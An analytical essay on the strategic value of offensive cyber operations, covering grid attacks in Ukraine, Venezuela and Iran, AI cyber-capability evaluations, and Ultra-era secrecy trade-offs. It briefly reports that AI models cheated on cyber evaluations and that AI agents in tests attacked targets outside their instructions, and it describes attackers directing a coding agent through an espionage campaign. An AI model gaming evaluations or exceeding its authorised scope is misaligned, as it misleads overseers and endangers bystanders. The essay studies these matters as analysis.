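Before the 2015 attack, the hackers spent more than a year inside the networks of three Ukrainian power companies, learning how the equipment worked. They then disconnected about thirty substations, flooded the companies' telephone lines and erased data to slow the repair. The outage affected less than 1 per cent of Ukraine's population. The attackers were lucky to get that far, because the companies had noticed the intrusion months earlier and done nothing about it.

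A year later the group returned with a program that could in theory have wrecked equipment at a substation near Kyiv. But the program addressed the devices incorrectly, which made its commands meaningless. Ukrainian engineers had also learned from the first attack and restored power in little over an hour.

NotPetya is the exception in Maschmeyer's study because it had a measurable strategic effect. He estimates that it cut Ukraine's output in 2017 by about 0.5 per cent. The attackers hid a data-destroying program in an update to widely used accounting software, and from there it spread by itself. It also hit Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, and led to American sanctions against Russia. Ukraine did not change its policy of moving closer to the European Union, which Russia wanted to reverse. The attackers controlled the spread better with BadRabbit, which reused much of the same code,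 but they took twice as long and achieved almost nothing.

The comparison between NotPetya and BadRabbit fits the trilemma well, but the comparison between the two grid attacks is less convincing. The second grid attack took longer and did less, yet Maschmeyer counts it as more intense because of the damage it could have done. His figure of 31 months for that attack includes the 19 months spent on the first. And because he measures control partly by whether an operation produced its effect, almost any failure will look like a loss of control.

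### Objections to the trilemma

In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, Healey (2022) agreed that the trade-offs exist but doubted that they make cyber operations as weak as Maschmeyer thinks. He wrote that bomber commanders in the Second World War also had to balance speed, scale and accuracy, and nobody concludes from this that bombing has little use. Maschmeyer (2022) replied in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that a bomb remains just as destructive if the victim knows it is coming, whereas an exploit may stop working as soon as the victim finds it.

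Healey also argued that most research looks at one attacker and one victim, whereas the operations with the largest effects reach thousands of victims through a shared product, as NotPetya did. Maschmeyer answered that attackers have less control at a larger scale, and that it is often unclear what goal mass disruption would serve. His answer is persuasive for a state in a limited dispute that wants to avoid sanctions and damage to its own companies, but a government fighting for survival might accept both. Healey suspects that cyber operations have looked modest partly because states have so far chosen to keep the stakes low.

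Maschmeyer expected AI to help defenders as well as attackers, while Healey thought few defenders could afford it.

The objection most relevant to premise 1 concerns sabotage in support of an armed attack. Healey cited a United States plan called Nitro Zeus to disable Iran's air defences, and an Israeli air raid before which Israel appears to have blinded Syrian radar. In such operations the software need only work for an hour or so, because aircraft then carry out the attack. Maschmeyer replied that Nitro Zeus was never carried out, and that Israel may have used ordinary jamming in Syria. Neither side therefore had a confirmed case.

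### Cyber attacks beside an army

Hackers could help troops in many ways. *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion* (2022) lists disrupting early-warning radar, interfering with command systems and flooding mobile phones with calls.

Kostyuk and Zhukov (2019), in *Invisible Digital Front*, tested whether hackers helped their own side's troops. They compared the timing of cyber attacks and physical violence in the war in eastern Ukraine, with additional data from Syria. If hackers were helping, a burst of cyber attacks should come shortly before or after a change in the fighting. Kostyuk and Zhukov found little or no effect. Hackers on both sides in Ukraine had trouble even responding to events on the battlefield, and in Syria the timing of cyber attacks was unrelated to the fighting.

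This is good evidence that routine hacking did not move the front line in those wars, but weaker evidence about a single, carefully prepared operation, whose effect would disappear in an average over many minor attacks. Such records also include only attacks that somebody noticed and reported.

On 24 February 2022, as its tanks got ready to cross the border, Russia launched a carefully prepared cyber attack on the satellite communications that Ukraine received from the US company Viasat, according to Reed (2023). In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, Bateman judged it plausible but unconfirmed that the loss of Viasat modems worsened communications at the front. Conventional jamming was already giving Russian forces an edge in the battle for Kyiv. He concluded that Russian cyber attacks may have helped the initial invasion modestly and had done negligible damage since.

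The trilemma's limit on speed mattered less for the Viasat attack, because an invader chooses the date of the invasion and can prepare for as long as it likes. The attack was large in scale and happened on time, but Russia still failed to take Kyiv.

Later in 2022 Sandworm attacked the Ukrainian grid again. *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how the group timed power cuts to coincide with missile strikes and then used data-erasing software to add to the damage. Alvaro Cardenas, a researcher who studied the earlier grid attacks, told UC Santa Cruz (2024) that such physical and digital attacks reinforce each other. They may well, but missiles were hitting the same power system, so the software's contribution is hard to measure.

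### The Caracas blackout

Early on 3 January 2026, US forces flew into Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Parts of the city lost power during the raid. If American hackers cut the power, this would be the clearest example so far of software sabotage helping troops on the ground.

President Trump said that "the lights of Caracas were largely turned off due to a certain expertise" the United States had. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Cyber Command, Space Command and other agencies had layered "different effects" to open a path for the force. Neither man said that hackers had caused the blackout, but unnamed officials did. According to SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack's Role in Maduro Capture Blackout*, they told the New York Times that hackers had cut the power, had been able to restore it within minutes, and had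 interfered with air defence radar. Fortune's *America hacked Venezuela's grid to literally turn off the lights* (2026) ruled out physical damage to transmission towers and power lines as the cause.

Footage from the ground contradicts the claim that a cyberattack alone caused the outages. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes videos and photographs of at least three damaged substations, with bullet holes, wrecked equipment, leaking oil and, at one site, fires. Grid and military specialists who reviewed the footage told CyberScoop that this damage alone could explain the outages. Patrick Miller, who runs a power-system security company, asked why an attacker ready to shoot up substations would need a cyberattack.

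*Imagery from Venezuela Shows a Surgical Strike, Not Shock and Awe*, a satellite image analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, found no sign of a campaign against electrical infrastructure, although it did identify a destroyed building at the Fort Tiuna military complex as a probable backup power plant. The footage is better evidence about the substations, because the analysis covered only four sites in detail and satellite images do not show bullet holes in a wall.

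The length of the outages does not settle the question either, because outages of about two hours were taken as evidence for both theories. Gary Barlet, a former cyber operations officer in the US Air Force, told Axios (*Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout*) that power returned at several substations within two hours, which would have been too soon if bombs had hit them. Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan systems engineer, told CyberScoop that the affected areas stayed dark for a couple of hours and that very few regained power within minutes. Experts in the same article took her account as a sign of physical attack. A third possibility is a graphite bomb, which short-circuits electrical equipment and might also allow a fairly quick repair.

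Outsiders cannot tell how much of the blackout software and explosives each caused. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, suggested to CyberScoop that hackers may have switched off equipment first so that more missiles would get through to destroy it. If the hacking or the missiles alone would have blacked out a district, there is no correct way to divide responsibility between them. The grid's fragility also makes the cause harder to establish. RUSI notes that one dam supplies 70 to 80 per cent of Venezuela's electricity and that years of neglect have produced large blackouts without any attacker. The records that could show what happened belong to the state power company, which may not have kept enough data, and to Cyber Command, which has no reason to publish its methods.

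Even a confirmed cyber blackout would be weak evidence that software was important to the raid. RUSI argues that the helicopters needed Venezuela's air defences out of action, and that jamming or bombs could achieve this whether or not the lights were on. Montgomery also called the grid an "easy cyber target". He estimated that planners probably needed months to find digital targets but only days to plan strikes on physical ones. If the officials' account is right, the hackers prepared for a long time to cause a brief, limited and reversible outage, as the trilemma predicts when an attacker puts control first.

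### The Iran war of 2026

Eight weeks later the United States and Israel attacked Iran. On 2 March, three days into the campaign, Caine said that Cyber Command and Space Command had been among the "first movers". Nextgov's *How Cyber Command contributed to Operation Epic Fury against Iran* (2026) reported his claim that their operations had disrupted communications and sensor networks and left Iran "without the ability to see, coordinate or respond effectively". The Record called his remarks the most public acknowledgement to date of Cyber Command's part in a major military operation.

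Caine's statement is stronger than anything he said about Caracas, but it is a claim by one side during a war. It covers space and cyber operations together, and the opening strikes also killed Iran's supreme leader and several senior officials. Commanders who have just lost their superiors may fail to respond even if their telephones work. There was little independent evidence. Breaking Defense (2026) interviewed seven former officials and specialists about how such an operation would unfold, and all seven said they had no inside knowledge of this one. An editor's note to Williams (2026), in *Digital Domains Are the New Battlefield*, described the cyber side of the war as one of the hardest parts to observe from outside.

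Iran's own operations were easier to see. A group linked to the Iranian state erased data at Stryker, an American medical technology company, and disrupted medical supply chains. The Soufan Center's *Cyber Operations as Iran's Asymmetric Leverage* (2026) took the attack as proof that Iran could still do damage far from the battlefield. CSIS's *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict* judged that such attacks were unlikely to change the course of the war, and that cyber capabilities tend to give "an incremental, not revolutionary edge". The two assessments are compatible, since an attack can cause a hospital supplier severe losses without affecting military operations such as air strikes.

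RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* leaves open whether cyber operations are most useful for opening an attack or can also sustain one. Unlike a side responding to a surprise attack, a side that picks the date can prepare for years and time the sabotage for the first hours, when the defenders most need their radar and communications. If most of the value lies in those hours, premise 1 of the act-now argument is strongest for a state that starts the war, which is also the riskiest meaning of "use them now". Venezuela and Iran are poor guides to how much cyber operations would help between equal powers, because the United States was so much stronger in the air that it might have succeeded without any software.

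## What AI models add to code-breaking and sabotage

Skilled teams spent months or years preparing the sabotage operations of the past two decades, and they had to repeat much of the work for each new target. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, can now do part of this work. In tests, they find unknown flaws in widely used software, write exploits for them, and move from one computer to the next without a person choosing each step. How much this adds to premise 1 depends on whether the models can do the same on a defended network in wartime.

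### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. It has about 20 computers in four separate sections, and an attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt.

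In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described the first complete attack by a model. Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. The table adds later results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and from a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (2026).

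| Model | Published | Complete attacks in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 |
| Two best publicly released closed models | July 2026 | 6 and 7 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank the leading models. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 per cent, and six in ten with about 26 to 88 per cent. Even the reported count for GPT-5.5 has changed. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gave AISI's first result as two in ten. The general improvement is clearer. By July the most capable American models were completing 28.5 of the 32 steps on average.

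AISI also measures the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is nearly a sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The margin is hard to estimate because the test set has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Some scores may also be too high, since models sometimes cheat. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

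Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download and run it. The other models in the table are closed, so users depend on the developer for access. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two other open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. One run using the whole token budget cost about $85 with either of two older Anthropic models and an estimated $46 with the better of the two open models.

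### OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyber capability, the highest cyber rating it had yet given a model. Under the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities, a model qualifies as Critical if it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, when given only a general goal.

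OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Because those flaws were public, Astra's training data might have included the solutions, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra scored 39 per cent on the second test, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze on OpenAI's figures. The perfect score may therefore have come partly from familiarity with the older flaws, though the newer ones may also have been harder.

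Astra found and used two zero-days during the second test, which are stronger evidence because a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody had published. In separate trials led by experts, it built an attack on a hardened browser that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

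Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reached a more limited conclusion. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 tasks on current software and hardware with no planted flaws, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. The model solved 63 per cent of the easy tasks, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, so the grades are only a rough guide to how difficult it found the tasks. It solved none in the top grade, and Irregular saw no successful attack on "fully hardened targets". OpenAI also described its browser and operating system as hardened, but the two companies may define the term differently.

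This rating led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release, and to restrict the model's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Developers have a commercial reason to advertise powerful products, but these limits make the claim more believable than an ordinary product announcement. Because of the restriction, the test results do not show what the public can do with the model, though an intelligence agency with special access might come much closer to matching them.

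### What the tests leave out

AISI's simulated network has no defenders or security software, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. Its designers also included a path for the attacker to find.

Leaving defenders out of a simulation greatly raises the chance of success for an attacker who often fails. Suppose each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success. If the attacker can keep trying, five independent attempts give an 83 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵). If half of all failures alert a defender, who shuts the attacker out for good, that chance drops to about 46 per cent. The detection rate is invented, but any realistic rate would lower the chance of success, and in wartime the attacker might also lose an exploit that took years to find once the defender is alerted.

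Research on detection suggests that models are better at breaking in than at hiding. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of simulated networks from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, includes security software on some of the computers. The models sometimes got past it by changing their attack code, but they left warning signs, and their results varied widely between runs. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites a judgement by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that attacks by current models tend to be fairly easy to detect. The centre published that judgement in March, before Mythos Preview, so it might be out of date, but Irregular's later figures support it. Astra succeeded in 59 per cent of long, multi-stage attacks, up from 27 per cent for its predecessor, while its score for evading detection rose only from 51 to 52.

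In April, AISI said it would build networks with active monitoring and a live response to intruders. As of October, its list of publications included no results from such a network.

Industrial equipment is a second gap. AISI's other simulation, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office computers it had to get through to reach the industrial ones. The newer version completed the simulated attack in three of ten attempts.

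A real plant is harder to attack than a simulated one if the attacker has never seen its equipment. The program that hackers used against the Kyiv substation in 2016 cut the power, but the part meant to damage equipment failed because it addressed the devices incorrectly. A model could have written that part much faster, but it could have made the same mistake. To catch the error before the attack, the hackers would have needed accurate documents or a copy of the equipment to test on.

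The target changes during a war because armies move equipment, cables get cut, and engineers switch to manual control, as the Ukrainians did in 2015. The largest models run in data centres, so an agent that uses one normally needs a working connection to the enemy network it is attacking. Attackers can avoid relying on that connection by installing a small model on the captured computer, where it can make decisions without contacting its operators. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* calls such programs "agentic implants" and notes that Google has reported early examples of AI-powered malicious software. But a small model will usually be less capable than the models in these tests, so the test scores would overstate what it could do.

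### Three meanings of AI code-breaking

None of these evaluations measures code-breaking itself. "AI code-breaking" can mean defeating the mathematics of a cipher, finding a flaw in the software that implements it, or obtaining a message before encryption or after decryption. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

Extra speed does not help much against the mathematics of a modern cipher. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try every 128-bit key. A model would have to find a weakness that cryptographers have missed, and the cyber evaluations are no evidence that it can. AISI's test set includes cryptography, but its longest task takes a human expert about 12 hours. No expert could break a sound modern cipher in that time, so the cryptography tasks must be solvable by some easier method.

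Faults in the program are a more promising target. Suppose a military radio should choose its 128-bit key at random, but a programming mistake limits it to 2³² possible keys, or about 4.3 billion. A computer that tests a million keys a second will try them all in 72 minutes, even though the cipher is sound. Astra found new flaws in browsers, operating systems and a database, which is indirect evidence that models could find such faults in encryption programs too. But the published examples are mostly memory errors, which an attacker can confirm by making a program crash or run a command. A radio that chooses its keys badly keeps working normally, so a model might find the fault harder to notice.

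The strongest evidence is that AI models can help an attacker reach a message on the device where someone writes or reads it. An intruder with full control of a computer can read whatever its owner reads, however well the message was encrypted in transit. Astra's attack on the hardened operating system gave such control, but it started from an account on the machine, which a spy would first have to obtain. Irregular also described a flaw in an up-to-date mobile device that let an application with permission only to read text messages alter or delete them. The flaw gave a spy no new messages to read, but altering an order could be more useful to a saboteur than reading it.

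So far AI has mostly made it easier to get around ciphers, such as by spying on the devices that hold the messages. This is easier to detect than Bletchley Park's codebreaking was. Bletchley worked from radio signals that anyone with a receiver could record, and reading a message changed nothing in the German machines. An intruder has to get into the enemy's equipment and stay there, which risks leaving traces. The intruder also gets only what that device holds, while breaking the cipher itself could expose years of recorded traffic from every device that used it.

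### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that suspected Chinese state hackers had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* lists technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among the targets, and reports that the hackers broke into several. Anthropic estimated that its model had automated 80 to 90 per cent of the campaign.

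Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), three Anthropic employees, wrote in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that the campaign stood out because the hackers connected the agent to freely available security-testing tools and let it run them. The agent searched for targets, broke in, moved between computers and chose which data to take. The techniques were ordinary. The campaign used 30 entries from a standard catalogue of attack methods, fewer than several accounts that Anthropic rated as low-risk.

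All of this comes from one company, Anthropic, which is a good source on what its model did because it could see the instructions the hackers gave the model and the commands the model ran. It was less well placed to know what the hackers did with other tools, how valuable the stolen data was, or who employed the hackers. The percentage also depends on how the work is counted. If an agent runs ninety scans while a person makes ten decisions about what to steal, the agent has done 90 per cent of the actions but may have contributed less than that to the operation's success.

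The campaign was also unusual. Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. In 69 per cent of cases, users had asked for help building tools such as malicious software. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 per cent, used a model to move from one computer to another inside a network. The share Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise. The sample covers only users whom Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, so it probably underrepresents skilled spies who hid carefully.

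### What American agencies have confirmed

In a cyber strategy of 6 March 2026, quoted in Just Security, the White House promised to adopt AI agents in ways that "securely scale network defense and disruption". "Disruption" suggests attacks on an opponent's systems. The strategy is good evidence of what the government intends, but it does not show that any agency has a working system.

Cyber Command, the US military command for operations on computer networks, received dedicated money for AI for the first time in 2026. It is using the money to try out commercial models and to build systems in which operators can swap one model for another. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, told Axios for *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* that these models could include Chinese open models. His job covers both attack and defence, but he ruled out running a tool without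 human oversight and gave no example of an operation that a model had carried out.

The evidence about the NSA is weaker. Kosiba's public remarks confirm only that the agency wants the models. In June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working at the agency, despite the company's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* both relied on the Financial Times story, so they count as one source. The Decoder added that it was unclear whether the engineers took part in active operations.

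Claims can also become more definite as they are retold. Antipov (2026), in *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic*, told Russian readers in August that the NSA was secretly testing Mythos on the networks of Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. Defense One's more cautious account that month mentioned only an evaluation of the model's ability to find weaknesses there. The Russian account implies that the model was already inside foreign networks, but an evaluation could use data the agency had collected earlier or a copy of an enemy system in an American laboratory.

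In September the NSA was also planning to reorganise into five mission centres, including new ones for AI, China and cyber operations, according to *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The plan suggests that the agency expects to use AI for years, but it doesn't show how well AI has worked so far.

### Whether skilled labour was the bottleneck

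The strongest case for AI as a wartime tool is that it could replace scarce people. Just Security's article argues that the number of skilled operators limits how many intrusions a state can plan and adapt at once. It cites Bateman's finding that Russian cyber operations became much cruder within weeks of the 2022 invasion, as the hackers used up what they had prepared. If they lacked the people to prepare more, a state with capable AI agents could keep up a campaign after the first days of a war. The article describes a future agent that works through a country's banks or power companies in parallel, which it says might be feasible before the end of the decade.

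CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* argues instead that attackers have so far mostly used AI to do familiar things faster, and that people still direct the work and check the results. Its main example is a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026. A single capable hacker used Claude Code and ChatGPT to search hundreds of servers and refine exploits quickly, but personally directed every stage. When Russian hackers built AI into malware called LAMEHUG, the security company CrowdStrike saw no meaningful gain in effectiveness.

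The Mexican case supports both sides. One person did what might once have taken a team, which fits the labour argument, but the attack still needed that person. The CSIS analysis also predates Astra, and the doubts it raises about AI-made zero-days concern what attackers were using, not what models could do in a laboratory. A state agency with early access to a model could use those laboratory capabilities in attacks sooner than a criminal could.

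Even when a model does most of the work in a campaign, the part left to people limits how many campaigns a team can run. If the model does 80 per cent, the same team can run at most five campaigns in the time that one used to take. At 90 per cent, the limit is ten. Novotny's promise of human oversight keeps part of that limit in place, because officers can review only so many operations a day. A government could remove that part by dropping the reviews, but in tests AI agents have attacked targets outside their instructions, and fewer people would be watching when that happened.

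AI models may reduce preparation time less than they reduce labour. Sandworm needed 19 months to prepare its first attack on the Ukrainian grid. If half of that was skilled work that a model could do ten times faster, and the other half was waiting for access or for a chance to test, the attack would still have taken more than ten months to prepare. The true split is unknown, but the tests in 2026 mostly measure the skilled work. In AISI's tests, models begin with access to the network, whereas Stuxnet's makers had to reach computers with no internet connection.

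Maschmeyer's trilemma implies that an agent that gains speed and intensity by attacking more targets in less time will also lose some control. NotPetya spread out of control without any AI. A model might instead ease the trade-off by studying each system more carefully than a hurried human team could, but the published tests measure whether a model reaches its goal and provide little information about damage to bystanders.

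Labour was probably the main limit on espionage against large numbers of ordinary organisations, and AI already helps a good deal with that. But a strike on one country's air defences at a chosen hour requires a way in, an accurate copy of the equipment and confidence that the software will work the first time. A model can help with all of these, but if a state has not secured access before the war, its agents may still have nothing useful to attack.

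## When a secret capability should be used or saved

A government that holds a working exploit, or can read an enemy's cipher, has to choose between using it now and saving it for a more important day. Premise 2 of the act-now argument, that the advantage perishes if unused, favours using it now. But using it can also destroy the advantage by revealing it to the enemy. Two probabilities therefore matter: persistence, the probability that a secret capability still works in the next period if its owner does not use it now, and stealth, the probability that it still works if the owner does.

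### How Britain protected Ultra

Ultra was the British name for intelligence from the more important enemy ciphers, including Enigma and Tunny. Reading a message did not reveal that the cipher had been broken, but acting on it could. If British bombers kept finding supply ships in empty stretches of the Mediterranean, the Germans and Italians would start to wonder how.

Commanders in the Mediterranean had to arrange an innocent explanation for how they had found a ship before they attacked it. Hinsley (1993) described the procedure in *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, a talk given in Cambridge. A commander sent an aircraft or submarine to a place where it would sight the ship, without telling the crew why. The attack could begin only after the crew had reported the sighting by radio and the enemy had intercepted the report. Hinsley said that the Germans and Italians came to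 believe Britain had 400 submarines, when it had 25, and a huge reconnaissance force on Malta, when it had three aircraft.

Those numbers come from a talk and may be imprecise. Hinsley also told the audience that reading the German secret service's Enigma had led to the capture of every spy who arrived in Britain. A letter to the journal *Cryptologia*, reproduced in *The German Enigma Cipher Machine*, pointed out that Germany began sending spies in September 1940, 15 months before Bletchley first read that cipher in December 1941.

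The cover stories did not stop Britain from using Ultra heavily. In his lecture *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, Hinsley (1992) put the share of Rommel's supply ships that the British sank at 20 per cent before their desert offensive of November 1941 and 50 per cent during it. When the stakes were high, the government pressed commanders to act fast. The International Churchill Society (2013) quotes a telegram in which Churchill asked what a commander proposed to do about ships carrying supplies to Rommel, and wrote that stopping them "may save thousands of lives". Two tankers carrying aircraft fuel sank within 24 hours. In July 1942, in what Hinsley called a rare exception to the rules, the authorities let staff in Cairo decrypt one valuable Enigma key, which saved time but moved the secret closer to the front.

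In the Atlantic, decrypts mainly helped convoys to avoid U-boats, and the British could not attribute that to reconnaissance flights. The Germans could see that they were finding fewer convoys despite having more U-boats at sea. British pilots therefore told their German interrogators about a miraculous radar that could detect submerged submarines from hundreds of miles away, and captured U-boat men repeated the story in letters home. According to Hinsley, a German enquiry considered whether Enigma was secure, accepted the cipher experts' assurance that it was, and blamed the radar. Britain was fortunate, since a more sceptical enquiry could have ended its access to Enigma messages.

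A capability can also lose its value while it stays secret, because the enemy can respond to its effects without knowing about it. The shipping losses led Germany to send more aircraft and some U-boats to the Mediterranean, and by the end of 1941 these had neutralised Malta as a base for attacks on the ships. Hinsley judged that this cancelled out the value of the shipping decrypts for a time.

### The Coventry story

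The best-known story about protecting Ultra is false. On the night of 14 November 1940, about 300 German bombers attacked Coventry and killed 507 civilians. In the story, Churchill knew the target in advance from decrypted Enigma messages and left the city undefended to protect the source. *Myth* (McIver, 2002) traces the story to three books, the first a memoir by F. W. Winterbotham, a former air force officer.

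Gilbert (2008), Churchill's official biographer, reconstructed what the government knew. By 12 November decrypts had revealed plans for a large raid code-named Moonlight Sonata, but not its target. Air intelligence listed five possible targets, all in London or the south-east. On the 14th the Air Ministry still thought the raid would probably come near London. Churchill was setting out for a weekend in the country but turned back because he expected an attack on London, and he spent the night on the Air Ministry roof waiting for it.

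A captured German airman did name Coventry, telling his room-mate that it and Birmingham would be the targets of a "colossal raid" between 15 and 20 November. Analysts doubted this because it conflicted with more recent information. Their mistake had nothing to do with protecting Ultra, since the government could have acted on a prisoner's remark without revealing that Britain was reading Enigma.

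The government took countermeasures, contrary to the claim that officials did nothing. A wartime note in The National Archives' *“Moonlight Sonata” and Operation “Cold Water” October-November 1940* describes a plan to jam the radio beams that guided the bombers, patrol over their airfields and attack the beam transmitters. The Air Staff issued the orders at 3 a.m. on the 14th. Gilbert instead describes Cold Water as instructions to rush fire engines and civil defence workers to the target. He adds that 100 British fighters were in the air that night.

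John Colville, one of Churchill's private secretaries, wrote that "no dilemma arose" over the bombing of Coventry, in a passage republished by the International Churchill Society. Coventry is therefore not a precedent for accepting terrible losses to protect a secret. The Mediterranean is a better guide, because Britain used its code-breaking often there and worked to make each use harder to recognise.

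### A model of the choice

Axelrod and Iliev, in *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014), turned the choice into a mathematical model. In a short talk about it, Axelrod (2014), in *Estimating the best time to launch a cyber attack*, described a trade-off between using an exploit before the target fixes the flaw and waiting for an event at which it brings the greatest benefit. The owner looks at the situation once per period, say once a year, and the model needs these quantities:

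- s, the stakes: what the owner would gain by using the capability this year. The owner knows this year's stakes but only the odds for later years.
- T, the threshold: the owner uses the capability whenever s is at least T.
- G(T): the average gain in the years when the owner does use it.
- w, the discount: the worth today of one unit of gain next year, typically 0.9.
- S and P: stealth and persistence.
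- V: the total value of the capability to its owner.

If this year's stakes reach the threshold, the owner gains G(T) on average and still has a working capability next year with probability S. A working capability will be worth V next year, as it is now, so this prospect is worth wSV today. If the stakes fall short, the owner gains nothing now but keeps the capability with probability P, which is worth wPV. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives

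V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV.

V stands on both sides. Collecting its terms on the left and dividing gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T) G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) w(P − S)].

The numerator is the average gain per year while the capability lasts. The denominator grows as the capability becomes more likely to stop working, whether from waiting or from use. The best threshold maximizes V.

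In Axelrod and Iliev's example, the roll of a die sets each year's stakes, from 1 to 6. They assume w = 0.9 and that using the capability halves its chance of surviving the year, so S = P/2. If P is 0.9 and the owner waits for a 3 or better, the chance of using the capability in a given year is 4/6 and the average gain when it is used is 4.5. The value is then 3 / (0.19 + 0.27), or 6.52. The table compares this with the other thresholds and with a much more perishable capability.

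| Use at this roll or higher | Chance of use per year | Average gain | Value if P = 0.3 | Value if P = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6/6 | 3.5 | **4.05** | 5.88 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 4.0 | 3.96 | 6.32 |
| 3 | 4/6 | 4.5 | 3.66 | **6.52** |
| 4 | 3/6 | 5.0 | 3.13 | 6.37 |
| 5 | 2/6 | 5.5 | 2.37 | 5.64 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 6.0 | 1.33 | 3.88 |

With a persistence of 0.3, the owner should use the capability at once even if the die shows 1, because it will probably be gone before a better year comes.

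The equation also implies that using the capability in a given year is worthwhile if the gain exceeds the expected loss of future value. Use lowers the chance of still having the capability next year from P to S, so the loss is w(P − S)V. In the durable case that is 0.9 × 0.45 × 6.52, or 2.64, so a gain of 3 justifies use but a gain of 2 does not. In the perishable case the loss is only 0.55, which is less than the smallest possible gain.

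This is also why greater stealth lowers the threshold. A stealthy capability is more valuable, but its owner gives up less by using it. With persistence fixed at 0.8, the best threshold falls from 3 when stealth is 0.1 to 1 when stealth is 0.7. If stealth equalled persistence, the owner would lose nothing by using the capability. Ultra came close to that condition as long as the cover stories worked, so the model supports Britain's frequent use of it.

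The spread of the stakes also matters because a secret is worth far more to its owner in a major war than in six ordinary years. Axelrod and Iliev suggest replacing the six stakes with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. If P is 0.9, the best choice under the formula is then to wait for a 16 or a 32, whereas with the ordinary die it was to accept any stake of 3 or more.

### Stuxnet and other cases

Axelrod and Iliev read Stuxnet as a case for early use. Its persistence was probably low because it relied on four zero-days, and a repair to any of them could have weakened it. Its designers had taken great care to hide it, and it escaped detection for 17 months. The stakes were high because delaying Iran's nuclear programme would be worth much less once Iran could make a bomb. The attackers apparently did use Stuxnet as soon as they could.

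The paper explains other attacks in the same way. Iran's attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco reached 30,000 workstations, but staff noticed it promptly and cleaned up within four days. Such low stealth favours waiting, so the paper infers that Iran's leaders saw high stakes in showing that they were not passive. Chinese espionage against American companies continued when the stakes were only moderate. The paper suggests that the spies expected their tools to expire soon or careless targets not to notice.

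These explanations are reasonable but hard to disprove. If an attack comes early, one can always suppose that the stakes were high, the persistence low or the stealth good. A writer commenting on a University of Kent blog noted that the case studies never give the variables values, but still found the concepts useful for discussing whether a change in circumstances makes early use more or less attractive.

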